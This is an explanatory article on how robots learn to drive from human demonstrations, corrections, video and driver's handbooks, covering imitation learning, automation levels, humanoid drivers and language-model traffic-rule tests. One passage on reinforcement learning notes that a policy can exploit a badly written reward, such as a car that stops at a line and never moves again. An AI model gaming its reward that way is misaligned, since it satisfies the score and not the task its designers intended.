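# Teaching robots human skills such as driving by demonstration and instruction, and deciding when they may act alone

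## What driving asks of a robot, and how people can teach it

Robot learning from people is the branch of robotics in which machines learn skills from human examples, instructions and corrections, rather than from a program that specifies every movement. Driving is its best-documented case. A neural network called ALVINN steered a van in the late 1980s after training on a human driver's steering, and driverless cars now carry passengers in several cities. The robot is usually the car itself, with a computer wired to the steering and brakes, though it can be a humanoid in the driver's seat.

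Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define autonomy as a robot's ability to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance. They describe a cycle in which the robot senses its surroundings, decides, acts, and then senses what its action has changed.

### The parts of the driving task

Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau report in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* that analysts have broken driving into as many as 1,700 subtasks. Most researchers use far fewer. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon proposed three levels, which are still in use. The strategic level is planning the trip, including choosing the route. The tactical level is maneuvering, which includes deciding whether to overtake, which lane to take and when to pull out. The operational level is controlling steering and speed from moment to moment.

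The lower two levels now appear in law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines an operational function as the small, real-time changes in steering, braking and acceleration that hold a lane or a following distance, along with immediate reactions to avoid a crash. A tactical function includes perceiving the surroundings and deciding on, signaling, timing and carrying out a maneuver. Engineers call the two together the dynamic driving task. This task doesn't include choosing the destination, so a robot can do all the driving while its passenger decides where to go.

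Hollnagel and his co-authors objected that such schemes seem to place control on a single level at a time, whereas a driver can hold a lane, overtake a truck and watch the fuel gauge all at once. Their model therefore has four loops that run simultaneously. Tracking, the fastest, corrects position and speed in under a second and takes almost no attention from a skilled driver. Regulating sets target speeds and positions over a second to a minute, monitoring follows traffic and signs for much of the trip, and targeting sets the goal. Problems in one loop can affect the others. A new arrival time can lead to riskier maneuvers, and a safety system that suddenly brakes can disrupt the plan set by a higher loop. Testing a robot's steering and route choice separately is therefore not enough to show that it drives well.

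The upper levels of driving are easy to put into words. An address specifies a destination, and a driver's handbook can state who goes first at an intersection. Maneuvers are only partly describable. The duty to give way fits in a sentence, but the gap a driver needs on a wet evening does not. Steering and braking mostly have to be taught by demonstration, because drivers do them without paying attention and can't explain much about how they do them.

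Experiments on lane changes suggest that drivers may know little about their own steering. To change lanes, a driver steers toward the new lane, then steers the other way to line the car up with the road again. Xu (2016), in *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control*, found that drivers in a simulator repeatedly left out the second step when they could not see, which on a real road would have sent the car off at an angle. In a real car, they completed the maneuver accurately without sight, and Xu inferred that forces on the body had guided them. People who leave out half of a maneuver when they cannot see would probably not describe it well in writing either. Recording drivers with only a camera may also miss part of what they are responding to.

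### The basic learning terms, at a stop sign

A robot car is 60 meters from the line at a stop sign, moving at 50 km/h. Its *observation* is its sensor data at that moment, such as camera images and its own speed. Its *action* is what it sends to the controls, such as a steering angle and an amount of braking. The *policy* is the learned rule for choosing an action from an observation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, write it as π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. The robot applies this rule, say, ten times a second. To stop at the line with even braking, it has to slow at v²/2d, which is 13.9² / (2 × 60), or about 1.6 m/s², for a little under nine seconds.

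A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task. If it includes the wheel and pedals, this one stop yields about 86 pairs of observation and action. A dashcam video of the same stop would contain the observations only. *Imitation learning* is any method that trains a policy from demonstrations, and *behavior cloning* is the simplest: train the policy to predict what the person did, given the same observation. Gammelli and colleagues set it out in four steps. Engineers collect the demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (often a neural network with adjustable numbers θ), choose a loss that measures how far its predictions are from the person's actions, and adjust θ to make the loss small. A common loss is the mean squared error over all N pairs:

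L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ)²

Here π_θ(oᵢ) is the action the network predicts for observation oᵢ, and aᵢ is the action the person took. If the person slowed at 1.6 m/s² and the network predicts 1.4, that pair adds 0.04 to the sum. Nothing in the formula refers to a sign, a line or a reason for stopping. Inverse reinforcement learning, a less direct kind of imitation learning, infers a reward from the demonstrations that would explain the person's behavior, then trains a policy to maximize it.

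*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrations. The designers write a numerical reward, for instance ten points for a full stop before the line and minus ten for rolling across it, and the robot tries different actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect over a run. But a robot with no other guidance has to roll across some lines before the penalty can have any effect. In their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues warn that such exploration can be costly or unsafe, and that a policy can exploit a badly written reward. If the designers forget to penalize delay, for example, a car that stops at the line and never moves again scores as well as one that stops and drives on. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be the better choice when the robot can fail without serious consequences in a good simulator.

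### Open loop and closed loop

A robot works in *open loop* when it carries out actions without using their results. Suppose the car at the stop sign works out its braking once, at 60 meters, and then ignores its sensors. The road slopes gently downhill, which reduces the car's deceleration by 0.2 m/s², so it stops about nine meters past the line.

In *closed loop*, each result feeds into the next action. If the car is doing 38 km/h halfway to the line when it should be doing 35, a policy that uses this observation brakes harder, at 1.8 m/s², and stops in the right place. Human lane keeping is also closed loop. *Influence of Hemianopic Visual Field Loss on Visual Motor Control* explains that crosswinds, bumps, curves and uneven tires keep pushing the car off center, and the driver keeps using sight to bring it back. Setting a destination is closer to open loop, since feedback on it is loose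 and arrives late.

The same distinction applies to testing. In an *open-loop test*, engineers replay a human recording and compare the policy's predictions with what the person did. This can be misleading. The network that predicts 1.4 instead of 1.6 looks nearly right in every frame, because the human's car in the recording slows down on schedule whatever the network predicts. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy drives. Its weak braking brings it to the halfway point too fast, a situation that may not occur in any of the demonstrations. Engineers call this gap between the training situations and the ones the robot gets itself into *covariate shift*, and it can turn small mistakes into large ones.

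### Driver assistance, automated driving and operating limits

A car that steers itself may still need a human driver. The usual way to distinguish such a car from one that drives alone is the six-level scale in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a professional body of vehicle engineers.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
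|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or helps briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in unprompted |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, within set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, within set conditions, and handles its own failures | Need not take over |
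| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives wherever a person could | Need not take over |

The important step is from level 2 to level 3. Up to level 2, the driver still performs part or all of the driving task, which includes watching the road, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. The person behind the wheel of a level 2 car therefore remains its driver even if the car goes an hour without help. From level 3 upward, the equipment is an *automated driving system* (ADS), hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. In the older wording that Just Auto prints in *SAE levels of driving automation*, a level 3 system may still rely on a person to respond to a request to intervene, while a level 4 system has to cope even if nobody responds. The levels describe how the work is divided, not how well a system drives, so a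 level 4 system can still drive poorly.

The stated conditions, called the *operational design domain*, are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which engineers designed the system. This domain can be very narrow. Under the European Commission's 2026 rules for automated valet parking, a car may park itself and return within a suitable parking area at no more than 30 km/h, and normally starts and ends each trip at a parking space or a designated handover point. European Union rules also provide for driverless vehicles that keep to a predefined area or to a fixed route between two hubs.

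A narrow domain makes a robot easier to teach and to judge. With firm braking of 5 m/s², a car stops in about 7 meters from 30 km/h and in about 111 meters from 120 km/h, so a parking robot can see nearly everything it might hit within its stopping distance. It also doesn't need demonstrations of highway merging. But the system has to detect when it is about to leave the domain, and this can go wrong even in a garage. If a brief positioning error makes a car seem to have left its area, the Commission's rules let it continue once it has confirmed where it is.

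### Showing, telling and correcting

Demonstrations show a robot things that are hard to put into words, such as how early and how hard a person brakes, and how much room to leave a cyclist. However, they don't explain the driver's reasons. Gammelli and colleagues point out that much of what a recording contains has nothing to do with the task, and that someone has to work out which parts the robot should imitate. Careful drivers also seldom get into trouble, so their recordings show few ways to get out of it. Amin and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence note that a policy trained purely by imitation can at best perform as well as its demonstrations.

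With text, a teacher can cover situations that no one has recorded. A few lines in a handbook explain what to do at a broken traffic light, and a vehicle manual gives the meaning of a warning lamp that the demonstrator never saw lit. Text also gives the reason for a rule and its exceptions. But it doesn't connect the rule to sensors and controls, so a model that can recite the stop-sign rule may still stop too late. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI* that a robot completes a task through physical effects, and that a plausible description of the task does not count.

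Some robot builders separate planning from movement in a way close to Michon's division. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes one such design, the household-robot policy π0.5. One model breaks a job such as cleaning a kitchen into short verbal instructions, and another has learned to turn each instruction into movement.

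A correction is an action that a person supplies when the robot is going wrong, often by taking over the controls. It shows the robot how to recover from situations that its own errors produce, which ordinary demonstrations tend to lack. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) compared corrections with demonstrations on eight manipulation tasks, some simulated and some on real robots. They started with partly trained policies and added either 100 further demonstrations or 100 practice runs in which a person took over when needed. The demonstrations raised the success rate by 32.7 percentage points on average. The corrected runs raised it by 68.3, although only the parts of those runs under human control were used for training. On a simulated task with a fridge, more demonstrations lowered the success rate from 39.6 to 30.4 percent, while corrections raised it to 90 percent.

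This is good evidence that where the data come from can matter more than how much there is, but it is weaker evidence about cars. The corrections came in four rounds with retraining after each, so the comparison does not separate the value of a correction from the value of trying again with a better policy. The real-robot results also rest on 25 trials per condition. Most importantly, a supervisor has time to react when a household robot fumbles a mug, but may not when a car is moving at highway speed. Corrections also require a robot that can already do some of the task and a person who watches all the time, and they cannot address mistakes that this person fails to notice.

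So a robot driver will probably need all three, and a person is there to take over while it learns. Whoever trains or approves the robot needs to know what evidence is enough for that person to leave. UN News (2026) reports that a draft United Nations regulation on ADSs would require them to drive at least as well as a competent human. The draft will be treated as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of July 30, 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Manufacturers usually present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A low prediction error on human recordings is not enough to support that argument, for the reason the stop sign illustrates. A month without interventions is better evidence, but only if it included situations that could have required one.

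## Recording a human driver and matching the recording to the robot's controls

Engineers need to record different things depending on how the robot will control the car. A computer wired to the steering and brakes can learn directly from recorded steering angles and brake pressures. A humanoid robot in the driver's seat also has to learn which movements of its own arms and feet produce those angles and pressures.

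### Electronic control or a robot in the seat

With electronic control, the steering motor receives each command as a number, and a sensor measures the wheels' actual angle. Engineers can put cameras, radar and laser scanners wherever the view is best, but they have to modify the vehicle or get access to controls that its maker may keep closed. This has become easier because cars with driver assistance already have the necessary motors. According to AEEmobility's *steering robot*, a trade-press item from 2024, companies testing cars used to need electromechanical robots to work the controls, but can now use the car's own cruise control and a steering function.

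A humanoid makes most sense where nobody will modify the vehicle. *Toward autonomous car driving by a humanoid robot* (Paolillo, Cherubini and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a nuclear accident, where a robot might have to drive utility vehicles to carry tools and debris, and operate equipment attached to them. PIBOT, a South Korean humanoid, applies the same idea to aircraft, which it flies from the pilot's seat. According to heise online's *Humanoid robot drives car autonomously*, the developers of Musashi, a humanoid at the University of Tokyo, argue that this approach could also save money, because a relatively inexpensive humanoid could drive any conventional car and nobody would have to automate the whole vehicle. Yet a humanoid and an automated car both need cameras, a computer and a trained policy, so the saving is more plausible if one humanoid drives several vehicles or does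 other work between trips.

Putting a robot in the driver's seat adds steps between the decision and the car's response. Kawaharazuka, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Task-specific Self-body Controller Acquisition by Musculoskeletal Humanoids*, explain that a humanoid with motors in its joints can reach its target joint angles almost exactly and still miss the result it needs, such as a certain speed. Musashi moves by pulling cables that act as muscles, which adds another source of error. Its pedal controller sends five commands a second, and at 50 km/h a car travels 2.8 meters between commands. The robot can also fail physically, since a foot can slip off the brake, fingers can catch on the wheel and a cable can fray. Musashi's developers took the speed from the car's own electronics, so for sensing they partly lost the advantage of leaving the car alone.

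### What humanoid drivers have done

Driving was the first of eight tasks in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition that the US Defense Department's research agency ran from 2012 to 2015. *Toward Autonomous Driving by Musculoskeletal Humanoids* (Kawaharazuka, Tsuzuki and colleagues, 2024) reports that the humanoids steered with one arm and needed a special support to sit in the seat. People helped the robots from a distance, and a dissertation, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), shows the operator interface that a team from the research institute IHMC used while its robot got out of the car.

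In 2014 Paolillo and colleagues put HRP-4, a humanoid 1.5 meters tall, in front of a driving game with a real steering wheel and pedals. The robot's camera pointed at the monitor, and software found the lane edges, calculated a steering angle and moved the robot's hands to produce it. The target speed was 25 km/h, and a person controlled the robot's foot remotely. The team left out intersections, traffic lights and pedestrians. The researchers had worked out the steering rule from geometry, so HRP-4 did not learn any of this from demonstrations.

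Musashi later drove a real car, a very small electric one, on a university campus. The team limited the motor's torque and fitted an emergency stop button. In one experiment, the robot pressed the accelerator, braked when it detected a person, set off again and braked when it heard a horn. In another, it waited at a red light and then turned right at an intersection. It turned the wheel with both arms, pressing its hands against the wheel without gripping it. Turning the wheel by about 180 degrees took 70 seconds, and the whole turn took about two minutes. The car moved only as fast as it does when the driver releases the brake, and a person had to tell the robot when to steer back. Kawaharazuka and colleagues report that Musashi did not detect lane markings or judge distances, and could not recognize traffic lights or pedestrians at night.

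Musashi learned to use the accelerator from its own movements rather than a human driver's. With the car's drive wheels on rollers, it moved the pedal at random for 60 seconds, which produced 300 data points. A neural network trained on these learned to predict how the car's speed would respond to the robot's ankle movements. When Kawaharazuka and colleagues set a target of 5 km/h, a controller using the network got within 20 percent of it in 0.9 seconds and stayed there. A hand-tuned standard feedback controller took 22.9 seconds, and an improved one took 10.7. Outdoors, the trained controller held its target speed poorly. The car slowed where the road had more friction and sped up downhill, and the roller data included neither condition.

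More recent humanoids have driven go-karts. In October 2025 the German firm TNG entered one in a show race against a sports car, but says that people helped to steer the kart (TNG Technology Consulting, *Humanoid robot takes the wheel*, 2025). The following month, two of its consultants gave a talk on seating the robot securely, getting it to turn the wheel, and driving it with a game controller (Klingmann and Weyer, *Selbstfahrende humanoide Roboter fährt Go-Kart*, 2025). The talk's title calls the robot self-driving, but a person drives when the game controller is used.

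On August 17, 2026, Symbiosis Robotics released a video of a two-legged Unitree humanoid driving a kart. The robot works the throttle with its right foot and turns the wheel quickly before it leaves a bend. According to IT之家's *机器人自己开卡丁车，共生知行发布人形机器人赛车Demo* (2026), the company's model converts images, language, the state of the body and recent actions directly into targets for the joints and hands. Symbiosis removed the separate controller that most humanoids use to follow a planned movement, because a robot can understand a task and still fail to carry it out. The report gives no speed, number of laps or number of failed attempts, so the video shows only that the robot can do this at least once.

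Ika, the automotive institute at RWTH Aachen University, asked in the title of a press release, *Straßenverkehr der Zukunft* (2026), whether humanoids will take over driving. None of the robots described here has driven in ordinary traffic. Electronic control is the sensible default for a road car.

### Four ways to record a driver

| Method | What it records | What it tends to miss | Where it fits best |
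|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumented car | The robot's own sensor data, with the driver's use of the wheel and pedals | Where the driver looked, and why | Electronic control |
| Teleoperation | The robot's own sensor data and commands | The feel of the car, and prompt reactions if the link is slow | Robots that a person can operate remotely |
| Motion capture | Positions of the driver's hands, feet and joints | Forces, unless gloves or pedals measure them | A humanoid in the seat |
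| Video alone | The road, or the driver's movements | The control inputs | Rare situations and large amounts of driving |

If a robot will control a car electronically, the simplest option is to instrument that same car and record a person driving it. The University of Pennsylvania's kart platform, go-kart-upenn, works this way on a small scale, with a person sitting in the kart and driving normally. At ten readings a second, an hour of driving gives 36,000 pairs of observation and action. The policy can learn from all of them without conversion, as long as the cameras stay where they are.

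In *teleoperation*, a person operates the robot from elsewhere, using its sensors. The commands fit the robot exactly, whatever body the operator has. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a man with paralyzed limbs drove a car remotely through a brain-computer interface. Software decoded his attempted thumb movements into steering and speed, and a click with his left index finger into a full stop. A safety driver in the car took over if a dangerous collision was near or if the accumulated delay exceeded two seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h travels almost 17 meters. A policy trained on demonstrations recorded with such a delay would learn the driver's late reactions as if they were correct. A remote driver also cannot feel the forces of the car's motion, which Xu's experiments suggest drivers use to complete a lane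 change.

BMW's trials of Aeon, a factory humanoid made by Hexagon Robotics, combine recording with practice in simulation. The news site DawatMedia24 reports that workers wore sensors while they picked up parts, so the robot could learn from their movements. The site calls this teleoperation, though the description is closer to *motion capture*, in which sensors or cameras track a person's body. Hexagon's president of robotics says that the transfer works best when the robot has the same form as the person teaching it. Aeon moves on wheels, so it resembles a person only in the parts of the body that do the task. A humanoid driver would similarly need arms, hands and feet that fit a person's recorded movements, but how it walked to the car would hardly matter.

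### The correspondence problem

Roboticists call the difficulty of matching a person's actions to a robot's the *correspondence problem*. It arises because the two differ in body and in viewpoint, and two cars can differ as much as two bodies. Using a standard simplified model of a car, Paolillo and colleagues relate the angle of the front wheels, φ, to the car's motion:

φ = arctan(ωl / v)

Here v is the speed, ω is how fast the car is turning and l is the distance between the front and rear axles. Suppose a driver takes a bend with a radius of 50 meters at 10 m/s, so that ω is 0.2 radians a second. In a car with l = 2.7 meters, the front wheels must turn 3.1 degrees. If the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for every degree at the front wheels, the driver turns it 46 degrees. A van with l = 3.5 meters and a steering ratio of 18 needs 72 degrees for the same bend. If a policy copies the 46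 degrees to the van, the van will follow a curve with a radius of about 78 meters and run wide.

Engineers can solve this by describing the action in terms that apply to both vehicles. They can convert the recording into the curvature of the path and the car's acceleration, train the policy to predict those, and let a separate controller in each vehicle work out the steering and braking. A humanoid must also convert the steering and braking into movements of its own body. Paolillo and colleagues turned the desired steering angle into hand positions, then adjusted these according to the force at the robot's wrists so that its hands would give way instead of straining against the wheel. Musashi's minute of random pedal movements served a similar purpose. The target speed can come from a human recording, and the robot can learn through its own practice which ankle movement reaches it.

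Viewpoint is harder to correct afterward. Engineers can account for a camera that sits higher than the driver's eyes if they know its position and angle, but they cannot recover what was outside the picture. A driver who leans forward to see past a parked van may brake hard for a child the roof camera never shows, so the recording pairs hard braking with a road that looks empty. Recording with the robot's own cameras does not solve this, because the driver will still see things those cameras miss. Engineers can at least use a second camera, pointed at the driver's face, to identify moments when the driver may have seen something outside the recording.

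### Recovering missing actions from video

Dashcam footage is plentiful, but it lacks the driver's actions, which behavior cloning needs. The usual remedy is an *inverse model*, which estimates each action from its effect. Its task is easier than a policy's because a policy has to predict what a person will do from what is visible now, while an inverse model can also use the frames that follow.

1. Engineers record a modest amount of driving in an instrumented car, so that every frame comes with a known steering angle and acceleration.
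2. They train the inverse model g to predict the action between two frames: âₜ = g(oₜ, oₜ₊₁), where oₜ is the frame at time t and âₜ is the estimated action.
3. They test it on recordings that they kept out of training, preferably from a different car and camera, because online footage will differ in both.
4. They run it on video without control inputs, attach the estimated actions as labels and discard clips with implausible results.
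5. They convert the labels into the robot's own controls, by way of curvature and acceleration.
6. They train the policy on these clips, usually together with recordings that have real control inputs.

In the earlier example of a stop from 50 km/h, if the model can tell from two frames a tenth of a second apart that the car has slowed from 13.90 to 13.74 m/s, it can work out that the action was a deceleration of 1.6 m/s². To get the speed from one camera, the model needs the camera's height or an object of known size, because a fast car with a high camera and a slower car with a low one can produce the same movement of the road in the image. The model also can't tell from the deceleration alone how hard the driver pressed the brake, because the same pressure slows the car less on a downhill road. Some actions, such as glancing in the mirror or holding a foot ready over the brake, leave no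 trace in the picture.

Zhang, Peng and Zhou tried the approach on online footage in *Learning to Drive by Watching YouTube Videos* (2022). They trained an inverse model on a small set of recordings with known actions, then used it to label hours of unsorted YouTube driving. They trained a network on the labeled frames and used it as the starting point for further imitation learning and reinforcement learning. This gave better results than starting from a network trained for ordinary image recognition. The final policies still needed either demonstrations with known controls or practice of their own, but the online video reduced how much they needed.

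### Learning a task from one video

*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two robot arms that attempts a new task after a single video of a person doing it, without estimating the person's actions. The system first estimates how far the robot has got in the task. It then predicts what the robot's own cameras should show next if the work proceeds as in the video, and derives the arm movements from those predicted images. Predicting the images therefore largely solves the correspondence problem before the system chooses any movement.

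The researchers tested HOST on 50 tasks that required skills absent from its training, running 20 trials of each with the objects in random starting positions. On the subset of tasks used to compare methods, it succeeded 62 percent of the time on average. The best competing system that was also given one video scored 43 percentage points lower. The best policy retrained on 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each task reached 56 percent. Collecting the demonstrations and retraining took four to five hours per task, while HOST needed an average of 29 seconds. HOST also kept its earlier skills, because learning a new task did not change its network. The retrained policy that best preserved its old skills kept only 43 percent of its original success rate on old tasks.

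Much of the gain came from how HOST lines up the video with the robot's work. When Chen and colleagues gave the model the whole video, it succeeded 21 percent of the time. Giving it only the part that matched by elapsed time raised this to 29 percent, and choosing that part by progress through the task raised it to 45 percent. It reached the full 62 percent only when the training targets also followed the video's progress. When a person moved an object during a trial, the success rate fell by nine points.

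The 29 seconds do not include the preparation, which used 193,462 recorded robot movements across 229 tasks and 5,847 human videos. The tests also used only one type of robot, and video does not show how hard a person grips or pushes. HOST matches progress because a person and a robot may fold the same towel at different speeds. A delay does not affect the folding, but a gap in traffic closes whether or not the car is ready, so timing is part of the skill of driving. A failure rate of 38 percent is also too high for a car, although it is acceptable for a robot that can drop something and try again.

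### Whom to record, and how to score the recordings

A team should record people whose driving it wants the robot to copy, on the roads and in the conditions where the robot will work. It makes sense to record several drivers on the same routes, because with only one, nobody can tell a necessary action from a personal preference, and a policy will pick up the bad habits that even good drivers have. Recordings of experienced drivers contain few recoveries from errors, so some teams deliberately disturb the steering to make the driver correct it.

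In 2020 three researchers at the University of Southern California proposed a way to score demonstrations automatically. They wrote the requirements of a task in *signal temporal logic*, a mathematical language for rules about quantities that change over time (Dawson, 2020, *Showing Robots How to Drive a Car…In Just A Few Easy Lessons*). Unlike older logics, which deal in true and false, it can handle physical signals such as speed, so it can measure by how much a driver kept or broke a rule.

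Two rules for a stop sign on a 50 km/h road show how this works. The speed v must never exceed 50, and at some moment before the line it must fall to 0.5 km/h or less, which counts as a stop. The score ρ is the smaller of the two margins:

ρ = min( min over the whole drive of (50 − v), max before the line of (0.5 − v) )

One driver peaks at 46 km/h and stops fully, which gives margins of 4 and 0.5 and a score of 0.5. Another also stops but peaks at 53 km/h, and scores −3. A third never exceeds 44 km/h but rolls across the line without slowing below 6 km/h, and scores −5.5. A positive score means the driver kept both rules, and the scores also rank the drivers.

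The USC team used such rankings to create rewards for reinforcement learning, so even a poor demonstration could contribute. In Dawson's example, a driver who skips a stop sign ranks below a good one, but the robot can still learn from how that driver brakes to avoid a crash. The researchers reported that their method needed only a handful of demonstrations where others needed at least 100, but they had tested it in a simulator resembling the video game Minecraft, not on a road or a real robot. The scores also reflect only what the rules cover, so a driver who brakes so late that the passengers lurch forward scores as well as a smooth one until somebody adds a limit on deceleration. It is safer to use the scores to pick out recordings for a person to review than to delete everything below a threshold.

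### What to keep in the log

| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| All sensor data, timed by one clock | At 50 km/h, an error of 0.2 seconds shifts every action 2.8 meters along the road |
| Position, angle and lens data for each camera | Engineers need them to estimate speed and to correct for viewpoint |
| Steering angle, pedal positions, brake pressure, gear and turn signals | These are the driver's actions |
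| Speed, acceleration and rate of turning | They show what the car did in response |
| Axle distance, steering ratio, tires and load | Another vehicle needs different controls for the same path |
| Route instruction | Without it, nothing explains why the driver turned left |
| Who or what was in control at each moment | Cruise control can speed up the car while the driver's foot is off the pedal |
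| Anonymous driver code, road type, weather and light | They reveal which conditions and drivers are missing |
| Scores, scoring rules and reasons for removing a recording | Others can then check the selection |

The entry on control is easy to overlook in modern cars. If lane assistance nudges the steering during a demonstration, the wheel angle reflects both the driver and the assistance system, and a policy trained on the recording will learn to imitate both. Engineers should turn such systems off while recording or log their commands separately from the driver's.

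The route instruction is useful for finding recordings as well as for training. HOST stores each video with its instruction and starting scene, then looks for the closest match when it receives a new task. If nothing is similar enough, it requests a new video. Chen and colleagues warn that this matching may become unreliable as the collection grows and tasks differ only in small details. Driving has many such tasks. For example, two approaches to the same intersection can look almost identical but require different actions because the traffic light is out of order in one of them.

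## Learning from manuals, driver's handbooks and spoken instruction

Text can cover situations that nobody has recorded, such as a broken traffic light. The hard part is making the text change how the robot moves the wheel or pedals.

A robot driver needs a *vehicle manual* and a *driver's handbook*. The manual explains the machine, including what each control does and what the warning lamps mean. The handbook explains the law and good practice on the road. The robot needs a new manual when it changes vehicles and a new handbook when it crosses a border.

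Common sense cannot replace a manual. *CheckManual* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a microwave oven with two buttons of the same kind, one for temperature and one for time. Common sense doesn't tell a robot which is which, and a humanoid has the same problem with the stalks behind a steering wheel. If a computer controls the car electronically instead, engineers have already connected it to the right motors, so the manual matters mainly for warnings and limits.

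Engineers can use text to guide a robot in four ways. They can train a model on the text, let the model look up passages when needed, have the model turn the text into a plan of actions, or convert its rules into automatic checks on each maneuver the policy proposes.

### Training on a handbook, and looking things up

Most of this research uses language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A vision-language model also accepts images. Engineers can *fine-tune* such a model on a handbook, which means training it further on the handbook's text or on questions about it. The model can then use the rules without looking them up. However, nobody can locate where it stores a particular rule, and it needs more training when the law changes.

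*Retrieval* leaves the model unchanged. Software searches a collection of handbook passages for those closest to the current situation and adds them to the model's input. Engineers can replace one country's handbook with another's, and can check in a log which passage the model received. But the search takes time and may return the wrong passage.

For *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) collected the official driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write multiple-choice questions from them, and checked the questions by hand. Their test, DriveQA, has about 26,000 text questions in 19 categories and 448,000 image questions covering 220 traffic signs and right of way at intersections. Most of the images come from CARLA, a driving simulator, where the researchers could vary the weather, light and viewing angle.

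The table gives the percentage of text questions that five small models answered correctly.

| Model | As released | With retrieval and step-by-step reasoning | With fine-tuning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B | 44.2 | 56.6 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 50.9 | 64.2 | 82.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 69.8 | 77.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 55.9 | 60.8 | 87.6 |
| Gemma-2, 9B | 71.0 | 76.9 | 87.3 |

Retrieval and reasoning together added 5 to 13 points, and fine-tuning added up to 27 more. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from familiarity with the style of the questions. GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached 92 percent with retrieval and reasoning alone.

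Even after fine-tuning, the five models correctly answered only 62 to 73 percent of the questions on speed and distance limits, compared with 86 to 92 percent of those on right of way and lane choice. GPT-4o scored 77 percent on the limits. On questions with images, GPT-4o struggled with road layout. It identified about 94 percent of the signs but answered only 51 to 60 percent of the intersection questions correctly. Its score on signs fell to 79 percent when Wei and colleagues replaced the wrong options with more similar signs, and it was 85 percent on photographs of real streets.

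DriveQA also tested whether this knowledge improved driving decisions, with mixed results. In one task, models predicted a car's path over the next three seconds of recorded human driving. Training on DriveQA reduced one model's average error from 3.06 to 2.71 meters and a second model's from 2.98 to 2.91. Another task was to choose suitable actions for a street scene, with 1 as a perfect score. Training on DriveQA alone lowered the first model's score from 0.55 to 0.41, but adding DriveQA to training on examples of the task raised it from 0.71 to 0.73. Handbook questions therefore seem useful alongside driving data, but not in place of it. The tests were open-loop, meaning the models' outputs did not control a car, so they don't show that a car would drive better.

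The scores are also out of date. *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) collected handbooks and theory tests from 15 countries, and GPT-4o got only 54 percent on the theory questions with a single correct answer. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a fifth of its roughly 70,000 questions, which are based on the traffic rules of five countries. The questions have five levels, from those about a single rule to those where one rule requires an action that another forbids. GPT-5 pro did best, with 87 percent on single rules and 44 percent on conflicts, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43 percent. Thirty human drivers answered a sample from every level and got more than 98 percent right.

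Poor vision explains little of this gap. When Ma and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5 pro still scored only 47 percent on conflicts. Retrieval and reasoning raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 35 to 41 percent, and fine-tuning raised it to 60. The leading models in this test all date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so 44 percent probably understates what the best models can do in late 2026.

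### Turning a manual into a plan of actions

In the third approach, the model writes a list of steps and another part of the robot carries them out. Tie, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Manual2Skill* with IKEA furniture, whose manuals are almost entirely pictures.

1. GPT-4o receives the manual and a photograph of the parts with a number on each, and works out what each part is for.
2. It goes through the pages and lists which parts join at each step.
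3. A second network estimates the position and orientation that each part should have, using the drawing and a three-dimensional scan of the parts.
4. Planning software finds a path that avoids collisions, and two robot arms move the parts along it.

For 50 items with six or fewer parts, 62 percent of the plans matched the correct one exactly. In a simulation that moved the parts without robot arms, the system assembled 29 of the 50, and most failures began with a faulty plan. A robot then tried to assemble four real items, ten times each, and completed 60 to 85 percent of the steps on average, depending on the item. But people helped by cropping irrelevant details out of the manual's drawings and pushing the parts together by hand. Tie and colleagues left screws and other fasteners for later work.

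Long and colleagues set a harder test with household appliances. Because real manuals are under copyright, they generated 1,107 manuals for 369 simulated appliances and had people check them. The 1,464 tasks have up to 18 steps and are split into three tracks. In the first, the robot knows where every part is and only has to match the parts to the manual and write a plan. In the other two, it must carry out the plan. It has a computer model of the appliance in one, and only the manual and a camera in the other.

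Their system, also built on GPT-4o, wrote a correct plan for 21 percent of the tasks but completed only 2.4 percent with the computer model and 2.9 percent without it. With neither the computer model nor the manual, it completed 0.55 percent, so the manual made success about five times as likely. Long and colleagues blame the failures on errors that accumulate from one step to the next. Even a robot that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete an 18-step task only 15 percent of the time (0.9¹⁸).

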